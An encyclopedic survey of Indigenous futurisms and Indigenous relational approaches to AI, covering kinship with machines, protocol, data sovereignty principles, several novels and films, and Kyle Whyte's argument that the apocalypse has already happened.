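# Indigenous futurisms and Indigenous relational approaches to AI

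## What Indigenous futurisms and relational approaches to AI are

Indigenous futurisms are fiction, art and scholarship that set Indigenous people, knowledge and sovereignty in the future. Many of their creators start from the idea that colonization was an apocalypse that ended Indigenous worlds, and that Indigenous people today are its survivors.

A related body of work, most of it from the last ten years, is about artificial intelligence. Its contributors include artists, historians, linguists and programmers, most of them from Indigenous peoples of North America, the Pacific, Australia and New Zealand. They ask what relationship people should have with AI systems and look for answers in their own communities' teachings about kinship, reciprocity and proper conduct. The two bodies of work share some vocabulary. For example, in the Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence Working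 Group's *Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence Position Paper* (2020), the media artist Jason Edward Lewis, who is Cherokee, Hawaiian and Samoan, describes a series of AI workshops as a way of making "future imaginaries", which are visions of the future that a group shares and uses to guide what it does now.

### Where the term comes from

Grace Dillon, a professor of Indigenous Nations Studies at Portland State University, coined the term "Indigenous futurisms". Dillon is Anishinaabe, one of a group of related peoples around the Great Lakes. In an essay for the magazine Grist, Dillon describes a literary and artistic movement that expresses Native perspectives on the past, present and future. So the label covers more than science fiction. Chelsea Vowel, who is Métis, gives the example of *The Cave*, a short film by the Tsilhqot'in director Helen Haig-Brown, in *Writing Toward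 a Definition of Indigenous Futurism*. A film database lists the film as science fiction, but it tells a traditional story that Haig-Brown heard from a great-uncle. Vowel asks who gets to decide that something is fictional if Métis people say it is possible.

Sources disagree about when Dillon coined the term. PopMatters, a culture magazine, gives 2012, the year of Dillon's *Walking the Clouds*, the anthology most closely tied to the term. The Grist essay gives 2003, as does Dillon in *Taking the Fiction Out of Science Fiction* (Dillon and Neves, 2021), a published conversation. Dillon explains there that the term was an homage to Alondra Nelson, who had edited a 2002 journal issue on Afrofuturism, the older movement of Black speculative art and thought. Dillon's own account makes 2003 the better date for the coining.

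The 2003 date comes from Dillon's recollection, which is not perfect on details. Dillon recalls switching from the singular "futurism" to the plural after 2012. But the plural was already in print that year, since the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Grace L. Dillon* entry quotes the anthology's introduction under the title "Imagining Indigenous Futurisms".

Dillon deliberately made "futurisms" plural, following the United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples. By Dillon's account, it took about three decades of struggle to get the "s" added to "Peoples". Dillon's own nations are an example of why the "s" matters. Bay Mills, in Michigan, and Garden River, in Ontario, belong together, but the US-Canada border runs between them.

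### What "Indigenous" means here

*Abundant intelligences* (Lewis, Whaanga and Yolgörmez, 2024) adapts a United Nations definition of "Indigenous". It uses the word for peoples who have historical continuity with societies that existed before European colonizers arrived, strong and long-lasting links to the territories where they live, distinct social, economic or political systems, and their own languages and cultures.

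It is not always clear who fits this definition. The first condition fits Hawaiʻi or Australia much better than it fits the Basques, yet Michelle Lee Brown, who is Basque, helped organize the AI workshops and wrote for the position paper. Vowel also takes up a political objection from the scholar Lou Cornum, that people often use "Indigenous" in a way that leaves out Black people without saying so. Vowel declines to use the word that way.

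The writers on AI insist that no single Indigenous view exists. The Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence Working Group reasons that communities develop their ways of knowing in particular territories, so their knowledge differs from place to place. The group adds that scholars did damage by lumping Indigenous cultures together, and that none of its members speaks for their own community, let alone for Indigenous peoples in general. It uses the word "Indigenous" as "connective tissue rather than descriptive skin".

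If there is no shared view, it is not obvious what "Indigenous-centred" guidelines for AI could contain. The group, which wrote such guidelines, answers that some ethical ideas resonate across many communities, and that each community should rewrite the guidelines for itself. The group lists as an open question how to work from shared values without suppressing those specific to particular communities.

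### Starting from relationships

One idea the group found in many places is that relationships come first. A relational approach starts from relationships and the duties they carry, rather than from the more usual starting point of separate individuals and what each one owns, wants or can do.

Dillon and Neves discuss a novel in which an Indigenous community, cut off from power and the internet, returns to an older rule that whoever gets a moose or a caribou shares it with everyone, beginning with the elders. Under that rule, the hunter is a grandchild and a neighbor first, so other people have a claim to the meat from the start. If we start from the individual instead, the meat belongs to the hunter, who may sell it, store it or give some away, and we would call giving some away generous.

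Both starting points can lead a hunter to share meat with the same people. A self-interested hunter might do so as a kind of insurance against a bad week of hunting. But the individualist expects a reason for giving the meat away, whereas the community in the novel expects a reason for keeping it.

Lewis and colleagues argue that engineers have built individualism into computing. The assumptions they list include that the user is an individual, that this individual puts personal well-being first, and that culture is a side effect of other things. They argue that these assumptions lead engineers to overlook trust, care and community. The claim is plausible for much software, which has accounts and settings for one person at a time, but it covers a whole field and is hard to test as stated.

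In many of the traditions these writers draw on, the relationships also extend beyond humans to animals, rocks and wind. A community that already has ways of dealing properly with beings that are not human can ask whether a machine might be another such being. Kinship with machines is the proposal that AI systems be given a place in a community's circle of relations, with duties on both sides. The working group posed this as a question and left it to each community to say what place, if any, an AI system should have.

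A related term is stewardship, a duty to care for land, knowledge or people on behalf of ancestors and descendants, without owning them.

### Protocol, and a robot on a chalk map

Relationships need rules, which these authors call protocol. The Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence Working Group explains that protocol, in its Indigenous sense, means "guidelines for initiating, maintaining and evolving relationships" with humans or non-humans. It covers both formal ceremony and how a grandchild behaves toward a grandparent. Each nation has its own protocols, as do many individual communities.

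In computing, a protocol is a standard that lets machines or programs work together. A web browser and a web server can exchange pages because both follow the same rules for requests and replies. The working group points out that such standards also carry assumptions about proper behavior, since someone had to decide what counts as data and as a successful transaction.

Network protocols and community protocols both give parties who may be strangers an agreed way to deal with one another. But a visitor who breaks a community's protocol wrongs somebody, whereas a program that breaks a network protocol only causes a message to fail.

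The first work in this line to put the two side by side was a children's robotics class. *Indigenous Knowledge Systems and Pattern Thinking* (Abdilla and Fitch, 2017) describes a one-day workshop in November 2014 for twenty Indigenous children, aged eight to twelve, from a primary school in inner Sydney. Angie Abdilla, a palawa (Tasmanian Aboriginal) designer, and Robert Fitch, a non-Indigenous roboticist, wrote the paper as a dialogue. Abdilla consulted Allen Madden, a Gadigal Elder, in planning the workshop, which took place on Gadigal country.

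The children drew a map of Aboriginal Sydney in chalk on a courtyard, with the Dharug to the west, the Dharawal to the southwest and the Guringai to the north. Then they built small wheeled robots from Lego kits and programmed them to follow a course across the map, which required crossing the boundaries between nations. People who cross such boundaries acknowledge the crossing through protocol, and the teachers used this to introduce the protocols of code.

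Nearly all the teams got a robot working and the children asked to come back, which is decent evidence that the class was fun and well run. However, the written feedback came from mentors, teachers and the project's own academic adviser, and there was no comparison with an ordinary robotics class. The paper's larger thesis is that Pattern Thinking, Abdilla's term for understanding the world as a web of interrelated things, could change how engineers design robots and AI. A one-day Lego class cannot show that, and Abdilla and Fitch present the shift as hypothetical. Some of the supporting material is weak. For example, the paper cites growing scientific acceptance that Aboriginal Australians evolved in Australia, but the genetic evidence points strongly to an African origin for all modern humans.

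### Alignment and alignment targets

In the dialogue, Fitch briefly describes how roboticists think about an autonomous machine. The machine's task is to maximize "a given objective (or utility) function", a score for how well things are going. It takes in incomplete information about the world and picks the actions likely to raise the score.

Much of the worry about AI concerns the goals that systems are given. Suppose a company scores a video recommender by minutes watched. The recommender may learn to keep people awake until three in the morning, which raises the score but is not what anyone wanted for themselves. AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend, including in situations that their designers did not foresee. This is a hard technical problem because modern systems learn most of their behavior from data and training, and nobody writes it out line by line.

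It also has a part that is not technical. Before asking whether a system is aligned, we have to say what it should be aligned to, which is called the alignment target. The target might be the instructions of whoever is using the system, the preferences of the people it affects, or human well-being. These can easily conflict, since a user can ask for something harmful to others, and people can prefer things that are bad for them.

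The Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence Working Group also objects to the last of these targets. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, a professional body that sets technical standards, named human well-being as the goal of AI development, and the group replies that this still puts humans above everything else. The group's own guidelines define "ethical" as "aligning with Indigenous perspectives on what it means to live a good life". As an alignment target, this definition is incomplete by the group's own standards, because there are many Indigenous perspectives and someone has to specify whose to follow.

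### Indigenous data sovereignty

Some of the data that AI systems learn from is about Indigenous peoples or comes from them, such as health records, speech recordings, stories and maps. Indigenous data sovereignty is the right of Indigenous peoples to control how others collect, use and share this data. Two sets of principles describe what this right involves.

OCAP is the older of the two. *The First Nations Principles of OCAP®* (2022), from the First Nations Information Governance Centre (FNIGC), traces it to a 1998 meeting of a committee that was designing a national health survey for First Nations, one of the three groups of Indigenous peoples in Canada, alongside Inuit and Métis. FNIGC is a non-profit that grew out of that committee. The principles were first called "OCA", and the committee added the P later. FNIGC is firm that they belong to First Nations specifically and are not a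 general Indigenous standard.

Participants at a workshop in Gaborone, Botswana, drafted CARE, an international set of principles, in November 2018, according to ELOKA, a data service for Arctic communities and researchers. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance published it in 2019. CARE was a response to the open-data movement and its FAIR principles, under which data should be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance's *CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance* page faults such principles for ignoring power and history. An archive could fully satisfy FAIR by putting an elder's recorded stories online in a standard format with excellent labels, even if it never asked the elder's community.

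| Principles | Letter | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| OCAP | Ownership | A community owns its information collectively, as a person owns personal information |
| OCAP | Control | First Nations may control every stage of research and data management that affects them |
| OCAP | Access | First Nations can get at data about themselves wherever it is, and decide who else can |
| OCAP | Possession | First Nations physically hold the data |
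| CARE | Collective benefit | Indigenous peoples benefit from the data, with equitable outcomes |
| CARE | Authority to control | Others recognize Indigenous peoples' rights in the data and their power to govern it |
| CARE | Responsibility | Those who work with the data build good relationships, local skills, and support for Indigenous languages and worldviews |
| CARE | Ethics | Users of the data minimize harm, serve justice and consider future use |

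Possession, which is not a separate principle in CARE, may be the most practical item in the table. FNIGC calls it the mechanism by which a people can assert and protect ownership. A community whose recordings sit on another organization's server has to trust that organization to behave well.

The two sets are compatible. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance's *CARE Directs Us Home* (2025) tells data users to put a community's own framework first where one exists, with CARE as a minimum standard, and it names OCAP among the principles that informed CARE. However, the first word of OCAP, "ownership", is disputed. The position paper calls for a fundamental review of "ownership" and "property" on the ground that both ideas come from non-Indigenous legal orders. Stewardship, as defined above, relies on neither idea. A community in a dispute with a company may still need to use the term "ownership"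 for a court to recognize its claim.

### A short timeline of the work on AI

- **2017.** Abdilla and Fitch publish their paper on the 2014 robotics workshop.
- **July 2018.** Lewis, the historian Noelani Arista and the artists Archer Pechawis and Suzanne Kite publish "Making Kin with the Machines", the essay that proposes kinship with AI.
- **March and May–June 2019.** Two workshops on Indigenous protocol and AI take place in Honolulu.
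- **January 2020.** The working group from those workshops releases its position paper.
- **2021 and 2024.** Abdilla's side of the project continues in Australia. ANAT, an Australian art and technology organization, supports an "incubator" in 2021, and a third workshop follows in Brisbane in 2024.
- **October 2024.** Lewis and colleagues publish the agenda of Abundant Intelligences, an Indigenous-led international research program that aims to rethink how people define and design AI, using Indigenous knowledge systems.

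## Fiction set after the end of the world

In a review of Waubgeshig Rice's novel *Moon of the Crusted Snow*, the science fiction magazine *Strange Horizons* complains that most apocalyptic fiction follows white people who miss the electricity, government and full supermarkets they lost in the disaster, and ignores the apocalypses white people have already brought on others. Indigenous writers who take up the genre have to decide which disaster counts as the end of the world, and many choose one in the past.

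### The five headings of *Walking the Clouds*

Dillon sorted the texts in *Walking the Clouds* under five headings. In a published conversation with Neves, Dillon calls them flexible and says they came from asking each writer what counted as science in their own work. The examples below come from the anthology's contents list in Santa Fe Public Library's catalog entry, *Imagining indigenous futurisms*.

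| Heading | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Native slipstream | Stories in which past, present and future run together | Sherman Alexie, *Flight*: a teenager slips into other people's bodies at several points in American history |
| Contact | Meetings between peoples, including aliens, told with colonization in mind | Simon Ortiz, "Men on the Moon": an old man watches the moon landing on television and wonders what the astronauts are looking for |
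| Indigenous science and sustainability | Knowledge of how to live in a place, built up over generations | Nalo Hopkinson, *Midnight Robber*: a girl exiled to another planet takes refuge with its native people in a giant tree |
| Native apocalypse | Disasters that repeat or continue colonization | Zainab Amadahy, *The Moons of Palmares*: an Indigenous officer of a corporate state goes over to a laborers' revolt |
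| Biskaabiiyang ("returning to ourselves") | Recovery of ancestral traditions after the disaster | Eden Robinson, "Terminal Avenue": a man facing a police beating in a future Vancouver remembers his family's outlawed potlatch, a ceremonial feast |

Critics often credit the word "slipstream" to the novelist Bruce Sterling, who used it in 1989 for fiction that unsettles the reader's sense of reality. Dillon objects that Gerald Vizenor, who is Anishinaabe, and Diane Glancy, who is Cherokee, were already using the word in the 1970s for experimental work that mainstream presses would not publish. *Sherman Slipstream* (2021) quotes Dillon's own definition, in which times flow together "like currents in a navigable stream".

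The headings overlap considerably. *The Moons of Palmares* would fit equally well under contact. In The New Inquiry's *The Space NDN's Star Map* ("NDN" is slang for "Indian"), the Diné writer Lou Cornum points out that Amadahy makes an Indigenous character the foreign oppressor of a people who honor the memory of Black slave revolts. Biskaabiiyang could cover the whole book, since Vowel quotes Dillon as saying that all Indigenous futurisms involve working out how colonization has affected you, discarding the baggage it left, and recovering ancestral traditions to adapt.

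### Two novels about collapse

In *The Marrow Thieves* (2017), a novel by the Métis writer Cherie Dimaline, climate change has wrecked much of North America, and most people have lost the ability to dream, which is driving them mad. Indigenous people can still dream, so the Canadian government hunts them and extracts their bone marrow as a treatment. It does this in new versions of the residential schools, which were boarding schools that took Indigenous children from their families to assimilate them.

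Frenchie, a Métis teenager, flees north with a group of strangers who become a family. Their leader, Miig, teaches them how the world got this way. Minerva, an elder, still speaks the old language. When the government captures her and connects her to its machines, she sings and dreams in that language. The machines break down and the school burns.

For Frenchie's people, an old disaster has come back. Conrad Scott's *Changing Landscapes* (2022) uses the novel as an example of "a sense of ongoing crisis", in which writers treat catastrophe as something that never stopped. The knowledge that saves people is their language, which the real schools tried hardest to destroy. Minerva dies before her friends can rescue her, and nobody restores dreaming to everyone else. The good outcome is much smaller, as people find lost relatives and the young keep learning the language.

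Rice, who is Anishinaabe, wrote about a quieter catastrophe in *Moon of the Crusted Snow* (2018). At the start of winter, the power, phones and internet fail on a fictional reserve in northern Ontario. As mentioned earlier, the community goes back to sharing moose and caribou. Then a heavily armed white man named Justin turns up asking for shelter and gathers followers. According to the LitCharts study guide, two young women later freeze to death walking home from a party. The next morning, Justin shoots a man who has come to beg for help, and Evan Whitesky, the main character, realizes that the chief has lost control of the reserve.

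Evan often visits an elder, Aileen Jones. She tells him that young people keep coming by and using the word "apocalypse", which she finds silly. "Our world isn't ending," she says. "It already ended" (quoted in LitCharts). She says it ended when white people arrived at her people's original home on a bay to the south, and again when white people followed her people north and began taking their children (LitCharts, *Colonialism, Oppression, and Trauma*).

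Aileen can speak of the world ending twice because she means that a homeland and a way of life ended while the people went on. She is expressing, in everyday speech, the claim that Indigenous people live after an apocalypse. The philosopher Kyle Whyte argues for the same claim, and the next section discusses his argument.

Aileen's knowledge is practical. She used to take the community's girls into the bush to learn medicines, and she asks Evan to have his partner, Nicole, show him some in spring, in case no more supplies come from the hospital down south. But tradition does not solve everything in Rice's story. Many people die that winter, and some of Evan's neighbors side with Justin. At the end, the survivors abandon the reserve and move deeper into the bush. Canada had put them on the reserve, so for them leaving it is part of the good outcome.

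### Corn on the way to Mars

ITVS's *The 6th World*, a fifteen-minute film by the Diné (Navajo) director Nanobah Becker, premiered in May 2012. Earth has become unusable, and Tazbah Redhouse, a Navajo astronaut, pilots the first ship sent to colonize Mars. The Navajo Nation has put its resources into the mission, according to CSDT's *Native American SciFi*. Corn growing on board supplies the crew's oxygen and will start agriculture on Mars. A company called Omnicorn has engineered the corn to have hardly any husks or tassels. This disturbs a Navajo general named Bahe, according to TV Tropes, a fan-written wiki. Tassels carry the pollen, which is sacred in Diné ceremony.

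The engineered corn fails in flight and the oxygen runs low. In *Recovering Emergence*, Powell recounts how Redhouse reconnects with her elders' teachings during the crisis. Ancestral corn makes life on Mars possible.

Becker's film, unlike Rice's novel, involves the loss of Earth itself. In the Diné origin story, people have passed through a series of worlds, and Becker told Reznet News that the future "in the Navajo way would be the next world", the end of one cycle and the start of another. The film's title therefore presents the loss of Earth as a stage in that story.

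Growing and selecting corn over many generations is plant breeding, and Dillon would call it Indigenous science, which complicates any reading of the plot as tradition beating science. The ship fails because it depends on one uniform crop, a familiar engineering mistake. An engineer could learn to pack a second variety without learning anything about ceremony, but the larger point of Becker's film is that people should have a relationship with the plant that keeps them alive.

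Colonizing Mars is awkward as a good outcome for a people whose own land was colonized. Cornum answers that Indigenous travelers don't have to plant flags or treat a planet as land belonging to no one, and that a person can be both an explorer and a caretaker. The standard is reasonable, but the film hardly tests it because nobody lives on its Mars.

### A toy robot and a lonely AI

Drew Hayden Taylor, an Ojibway writer from Curve Lake First Nation in Ontario, published the story collection *Take Us to Your Chief* in 2016. Two of its nine stories are about machines that talk.

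In *Mr. Gizmo*, a seventeen-year-old Kwakwaka'wakw boy on an island off Canada's west coast has just come home from his grandmother's funeral. His father died in prison, his mother disappeared in Vancouver, and his grandfather has passed out drunk down the hall. The boy is sitting in his room with his grandfather's gun, thinking about suicide, when a plastic robot his father gave him tells him to stop pointing the gun around.

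The boy asks how long the robot has been conscious. "I have always been… conscious, as you put it," it replies, and says the same of the boy's bed and bike. It is a spirit much older than the date of manufacture stamped on its plastic. In most stories about thinking machines, someone builds a mind and the suspense is about whether it worked, but nobody built this robot's mind. The boy's grandfather had taught him that everything in creation is animate, a belief the boy had put in the same category as Santa Claus.

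The robot has watched epidemics, reserves and residential schools end one world after another, and it calls its conversation with the boy a "cultural intervention". The boy also has knowledge to share, and the robot is annoyed that he knows enough to correct its claim that his people worship its kind. He heard from an elder at a potlatch that they respect and honor the spirits, because all are equal.

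In Smith (2016), *Author charts a new path with Indigenous Sci-Fi*, Taylor explains that young people are tomorrow's elders, so a suicide robs later generations of an elder's wisdom. This is a heavy thing to put on a grieving teenager. The robot also listens when he says how alone he feels, and it refuses to promise that things will improve ("We're spirits, not fortune tellers"). The boy puts the gun back. The good outcome is that he stays alive, although his circumstances have not changed.

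The other story, "I Am… Am I", is about an actual AI. A program in a sealed laboratory becomes self-aware, and an ethicist, Gayle Chambers, feeds it encyclopedias. It asks whether it has a soul. It decides that many Christians and Muslims would not welcome its existence, then takes comfort in finding that many Aboriginal cultures believe everything has a spirit. It asks to read more, learns about the history of conquest, and feels guilty because the people who destroyed the Aboriginal nations also made it. Overnight it erases itself, leaving the message "I was."

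According to the belief that comforts the AI, both it and the toy have spirits. But the toy lives in a family's house and has something to do there, while the AI has one visitor, who goes home at night. The AI has read about kinship but has no kin, and Chambers's colleague remarks that it has never met a Native person.

It also misreads the history, saying of Native people that "they are not alive anymore" and listing the Tasmanians among vanished peoples. But Angie Abdilla, who ran the robotics class in Sydney, is Tasmanian Aboriginal. No one in the laboratory corrects the mistake. An AI that learns about Indigenous people only from documents about their destruction could easily make the same one.

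### Who counts as kin

Other writers have given artificial beings Indigenous identities. The narrator of Mari Kurisato's "Seed Children", in the 2020 anthology *Love After the End*, is the recreated mind of an Anishinaabe scientist in a synthetic body. The law forbids synthetic people from leaving a dying Earth. A later section discusses "Dreams of Kuanoʻo", a story from the Honolulu workshops.

Kai Minosh Pyle's "How to Survive the Apocalypse for Native Girls", from the same anthology, is a useful warning to anyone who would extend kinship to machines, although it has no AI in it. *I'm Writing This All Down So I Don't Forget* (Ferlic, 2025) is a close reading of the story. In the story, an Anishinaabe community has survived the apocalypse and governs itself by Kinship Laws. The narrator, Nigig, is a young Two-Spirit woman (some Indigenous people use "Two-Spirit" for identities outside European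 norms of gender and sexuality). She goes looking for a missing friend, Migizi, who did not fit the community's idea of a girl.

Migizi's relatives had shut their doors on Migizi in winter, and the clan's leader tells Nigig that they did so precisely because of kinship. Migizi had once advised Nigig to always ask, "who is being excluded here?" Nigig leaves with her girlfriend and her girlfriend's grandmother to make a family elsewhere.

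Ferlic blames gender rules that missionaries and residential schools imposed and that the clan now enforces in the name of kinship. But the problem would exist even without those rules, because a community that gives people standing through kinship has to decide who is kin, and whoever decides can leave people out. Such a community could accept a robot and still exclude Migizi.

### The dispute over *Trail of Lightning*

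Taylor is not Kwakwaka'wakw, though Taylor's partner was at the time of writing. In a note that Douglas & McIntyre published with the collection, Taylor describes asking the partner's cousin for traditional stories about objects that speak, working them into "Mr. Gizmo", and sending the cousin the draft. The cousin replied on the day the manuscript was due. Families or communities own many Kwakwaka'wakw stories, and Taylor could not use any of these. Taylor removed them and invented the legends that the robot mentions.

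Rebecca Roanhorse's novel *Trail of Lightning* (2018) takes place in the Diné homeland after climate change has flooded much of the world. Its hero hunts monsters, and the Holy People of Diné tradition appear as characters, one of them in a red velvet suit. Roanhorse is Black and Ohkay Owingeh, a Pueblo people of New Mexico, and is Diné only by marriage. Roanhorse had already won the Hugo and Nebula awards for a story in which, as MediaCommons' *On Indigenous Futurism* describes it, Indigenous people perform "ancient rituals" for virtual-reality tourists.

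In November 2018, fourteen Diné writers and scholars published an open letter calling the book an appropriation of Diné beliefs. American Indians in Children's Literature's *Open Letter* (2018) reproduces parts of it. The signers also object to earlier novelists, such as the white mystery writer Tony Hillerman, but they say Roanhorse's marriage makes the offense worse and call the book "a betrayal of trust and kinship". In their view, someone who joins a family takes on duties toward its stories without gaining permission to use them.

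The historian Jennifer Denetdale, one of the signers, gives a further reason in *New novel twists Diné teachings, spirituality*. She writes that Roanhorse mixes the sacred with evil that Diné people would never speak of, and quotes another Diné writer who says that depicting such evil is "a calling into being". If that is right, labeling the book fiction does not make it harmless.

Roanhorse has Diné defenders too. A Diné reviewer in Strange Horizons called the book powerful, unlike anything the reviewer had read, and written above all for Diné readers. The reviewer had never pictured the Holy People this way and enjoyed it because, in the reviewer's view, stories are alive and change as people do. In *The Dangers of the Appropriation Critique*, Jawort (2019), who is Northern Cheyenne, accepts that harmful stereotypes are a fair concern but thinks the idea of appropriation has stretched too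 far, so that critics dismiss an artist's vision for political reasons.

The two sides disagree about whether sacred figures may be reinvented and who can give permission. Taylor could ask a relative who knew the rule. The signers acknowledge that the Diné have no board that rules on such questions. Debbie Reese, the Nambé Pueblo critic who runs American Indians in Children's Literature, at first recommended the novel but withdrew her recommendation after hearing from Diné readers. When people asked who had authorized the letter, Reese replied that they could equally ask who had authorized Roanhorse's advisers.

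Reese's caution seems right for outsiders. Enthusiastic Diné readers show that opinion is divided, but they cannot give outsiders permission to use what others hold sacred. Diné artists also have to be careful. Becker told the Navajo Times that respecting taboos is a challenge for Navajo filmmakers, and *The 6th World* shows its holy figure only as a hint of a shape in some sparks.

### What fiction can establish

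These works are good evidence of what their writers fear and value. They can also expose the assumption that Indigenous people belong to the past. Cornum recalls how a 1904 photograph of the Apache leader Geronimo in a Cadillac shocked people who thought this way, and a Navajo astronaut may have the same effect now.

The Diné reviewer of *Trail of Lightning* quotes the Lumbee scholar Bryan Brayboy, who calls stories "real and legitimate sources of data". This fits stories that a community has kept for generations, which may record a flood or the right season for a plant. It fits a new plot by a single author less well. Taylor wrote six of the nine stories in two months, and anyone who cites the legends in "Mr. Gizmo" as Kwakwaka'wakw tradition will be citing Taylor's fiction.

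Authors also decide what works in their stories. Omnicorn's corn fails because Becker wrote the script that way, and a seed company could fund a film in which the corn feeds everyone. Only the historical parts of these stories, such as the taking of children, support claims about the real world, and the evidence for that history is in archives and survivors' testimony.

Dillon predicts from Rice's novel that people who have lived through an apocalypse may know how to work together in any crisis. This is a sensible hypothesis, and testing it would require comparing how real communities have coped with blackouts, floods and epidemics, including communities that coped badly. Survivorship bias is also a problem. The Beothuk of Newfoundland, who are also on the AI's list, did not survive as a separate people, so no Beothuk novelist can describe where their knowledge fell short.

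Recovering older culture does not always help people in this fiction. Scott notes that in Alexie's "Distances", which Dillon classed as Native apocalypse, older parts of the culture come back and almost nobody is better off. Anyone who cites Rice to show that old knowledge saves communities needs to explain why they leave out Alexie.

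## Kyle Whyte's argument that the apocalypse has already happened

In Rice's novel, Aileen Jones says that her people's world has already ended. Kyle Whyte, a philosopher at the University of Michigan, defends the same idea as a claim about real history. He is an enrolled member of the Citizen Potawatomi Nation, according to For The Wild's podcast interview *Kyle Whyte on the Colonial Genesis of Climate Change*. The Potawatomi are one of the Anishinaabe peoples, and most of his examples come from the Great Lakes.

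Whyte makes the argument in two papers. *Our Ancestors' Dystopia Now* (2016) is about conservation, and *Indigenous science (fiction) for the Anthropocene* (2018) is about time, storytelling and allies. "Anthropocene" is a proposed name for the geological epoch in which humans began to change the whole planet. Much of the writing about it describes a stable world about to enter a horrifying climate crisis. Whyte thinks this is the wrong story for peoples whose world collapsed generations ago.

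### What the ancestors would have called dystopia

Whyte credits the starting idea to his friend Lee Sprague, a Potawatomi and Odawa environmental advocate. Sprague often reminds him that Anishinaabe people already live in what their ancestors would have understood as a dystopian future.

Whyte writes that Anishinaabe ancestors would have been "surprised and horrified" at how much changed in so short a time. Around 1800, Anishinaabe society followed a "seasonal round", in which clans, lodges, bands and villages held authority at different times of year to keep up with changes in the ecosystem. The United States later claimed Anishinaabe land, moved some of the people to Kansas and Oklahoma, and confined others to reservations. Most Americans today have never heard of the Anishinaabe. Lake sturgeon, a fish that can live for a century and gives one clan its identity, has fallen to less than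 one percent of its old numbers.

Whyte most stresses the loss of collective agency, a people's ability to run its own affairs and respond together when conditions change. Before the reservations, a community could follow the fish or the rice when they moved. *Our Ancestors' Dystopia Now* points out that a community confined within fixed boundaries can't, which is part of why climate change now threatens it so much.

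Whyte then compares this history with what other people fear. Climate fiction and journalism warn of collapsing ecosystems, lost species, economic crashes and forced relocation, all of which Indigenous peoples have already been through. Whyte quotes Robin Kimmerer, who describes the Potawatomi removal from the Great Lakes to the southern plains as forced adaptation to a new climate and sees today's crisis as a repeat of it.

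Whyte also draws on conversations with Preston Hardison, a policy analyst for the Tulalip Tribes, about what it means to lose a species. They think that for many Indigenous peoples, losing local access to an important plant or animal is comparable to its extinction. It may well feel that way to the people who relied on it. But people can bring sturgeon back to a river as long as some survive elsewhere, which is not possible once a species is extinct.

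### How stories of a coming crisis leave people out

A story that runs from stability to crisis assumes things are stable now. People already living in a crisis don't fit, so the storyteller has to leave them out or pretend the crisis hasn't reached them yet.

Whyte finds the pretense in academic articles meant to praise Indigenous peoples. Paul Havemann, for example, writes that Indigenous and other "place-based" peoples still live "in harmony with nature as all our ancestors once did". Whyte calls the people in such accounts "Holocene survivors", after the geological epoch before the proposed Anthropocene. Such people could exist only if colonialism had missed them. He suspects that the idea appeals to allies because it leaves someone for them to save, as in the film *Avatar*, where a white outsider becomes the hero of an alien people's resistance.

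He then asks what the allies' own ancestors would have thought of the present. For centuries, French, British and American colonists could not dominate the Anishinaabe and their partners around the Great Lakes. To a settler of that period, a future in which Indigenous nations had little power to resist would have seemed a wonderful fantasy. On this view, settlers designed much of the present world as a gift to their descendants, and the Anishinaabe ancestors would have called that same world dystopian.

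This part of the argument is speculative, as Whyte says. He infers what allies want from a handful of publications and admits that he doesn't know what else their work has achieved. His criticism of "Holocene survivors" is better supported, because readers can check the wording he quotes.

### Spiraling time

Whyte's claims about what the ancestors would think depend on what he calls spiraling time. The Anishinaabe word *aanikoobijigan* means both "ancestor" and "descendant". A woman alive today is a descendant of the people who signed the treaties and will be an ancestor to children born in 2150. Whyte describes her as living alongside both, in a story that all of them are still telling. He says that spiraling time also moves forward and leaves room for ordinary planning.

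Whyte puts this into practice through "counterfactual dialogue", in which the living ask how their ancestors and descendants would interpret the present situation and what they would recommend. He imagines how Anishinaabe people from the early United States would see the present. He thinks the missing plants and animals would surprise them less than how little power women have, the lack of consent and trust between peoples, and how little nonhuman beings count in human affairs. Likewise, he expects future generations to care less about whether a ceremony survives in its exact form than about having spiritual lives and political relationships they can trust. So a community can take up new practices if they serve those ends.

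One objection is that the dead can't correct anyone who misreports them, so two people who disagree about opening a mine could each claim the ancestors' support. Whyte concedes that the sources about the past are limited and often biased, and that the ancestors had many flaws, but he replies that the dialogue does not need historical accuracy. His claim about women, for instance, is partly conditional. He argues that if the seasonal round had ever flourished fully, it could not have disrespected women as leaders.

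This answer saves the method, but only as a way for a community to work out its ideals, with a useful reminder to consider people who can't attend the meeting. The method can't settle which of the two people arguing over the mine is right.

### Acting without dread

*Our Ancestors' Dystopia Now* begins with the conservationists Philip Cafaro and Richard Primack, who argue that driving any species to extinction is a great wrong because it cuts short a unique story. Whyte wondered whether Indigenous peoples restoring native species felt the same dread of extinction. He concluded that they mostly start instead with the relationships between particular people and particular species. They might value polar bears they have never met, but would be unlikely to talk about the bears without talking about the communities that live with them.

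His main example is the sturgeon. In the early 2000s, the Little River Band of Ottawa Indians, in Michigan, set up a group of tribal members and biologists who began each meeting with a ceremony and talked over a feast. The tribe then built the first streamside facility for raising young sturgeon for release. Every September, people from across the watershed, including many non-Indigenous families, carry the fish to the river in buckets. The event can draw hundreds of people.

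Whyte writes that such projects are "not based on dread of certain futures". They come from the experience of having already lost species and carried on. He also relays a point from Deb McGregor, an Ojibwe scholar, that the period since colonization is a very small part of Anishinaabe history. A disaster that has lasted two or three centuries looks less final to people who count their past in thousands of years.

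He judges the sturgeon project partly by whether the Band and its settler neighbors get along better. His evidence for this is weak because it comes from conversations with people who attended. The paper also doesn't report how many of the released fish survived.

Dread can also be useful, since it gets people to build flood walls. Whyte rejects it as a motive for planning but doesn't object to planning itself, and his examples involve plenty of preparation. The Menominee's reservation in the Great Lakes region is about a fiftieth the size of their former territory. They have run a timber business since the 1850s that keeps the forest standing, and their college hosts international conferences on climate change.

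### How many people died after 1492

Much of the dystopia Whyte describes dates from the nineteenth century or later, but the wider claim that Indigenous peoples survived an apocalypse also rests on the deaths that followed Columbus's arrival. Koch, Brierley and colleagues (2019), in *Earth system impacts of the European arrival and Great Dying*, combined 119 published regional estimates and estimated that 60.5 million people lived in the Americas in 1492. By 1600 about 6 million were left, a loss of 90 percent. Roughly a tenth of the world's population had died, according to The World's *European colonization of the Americas killed 10 percent of world population* (2019).

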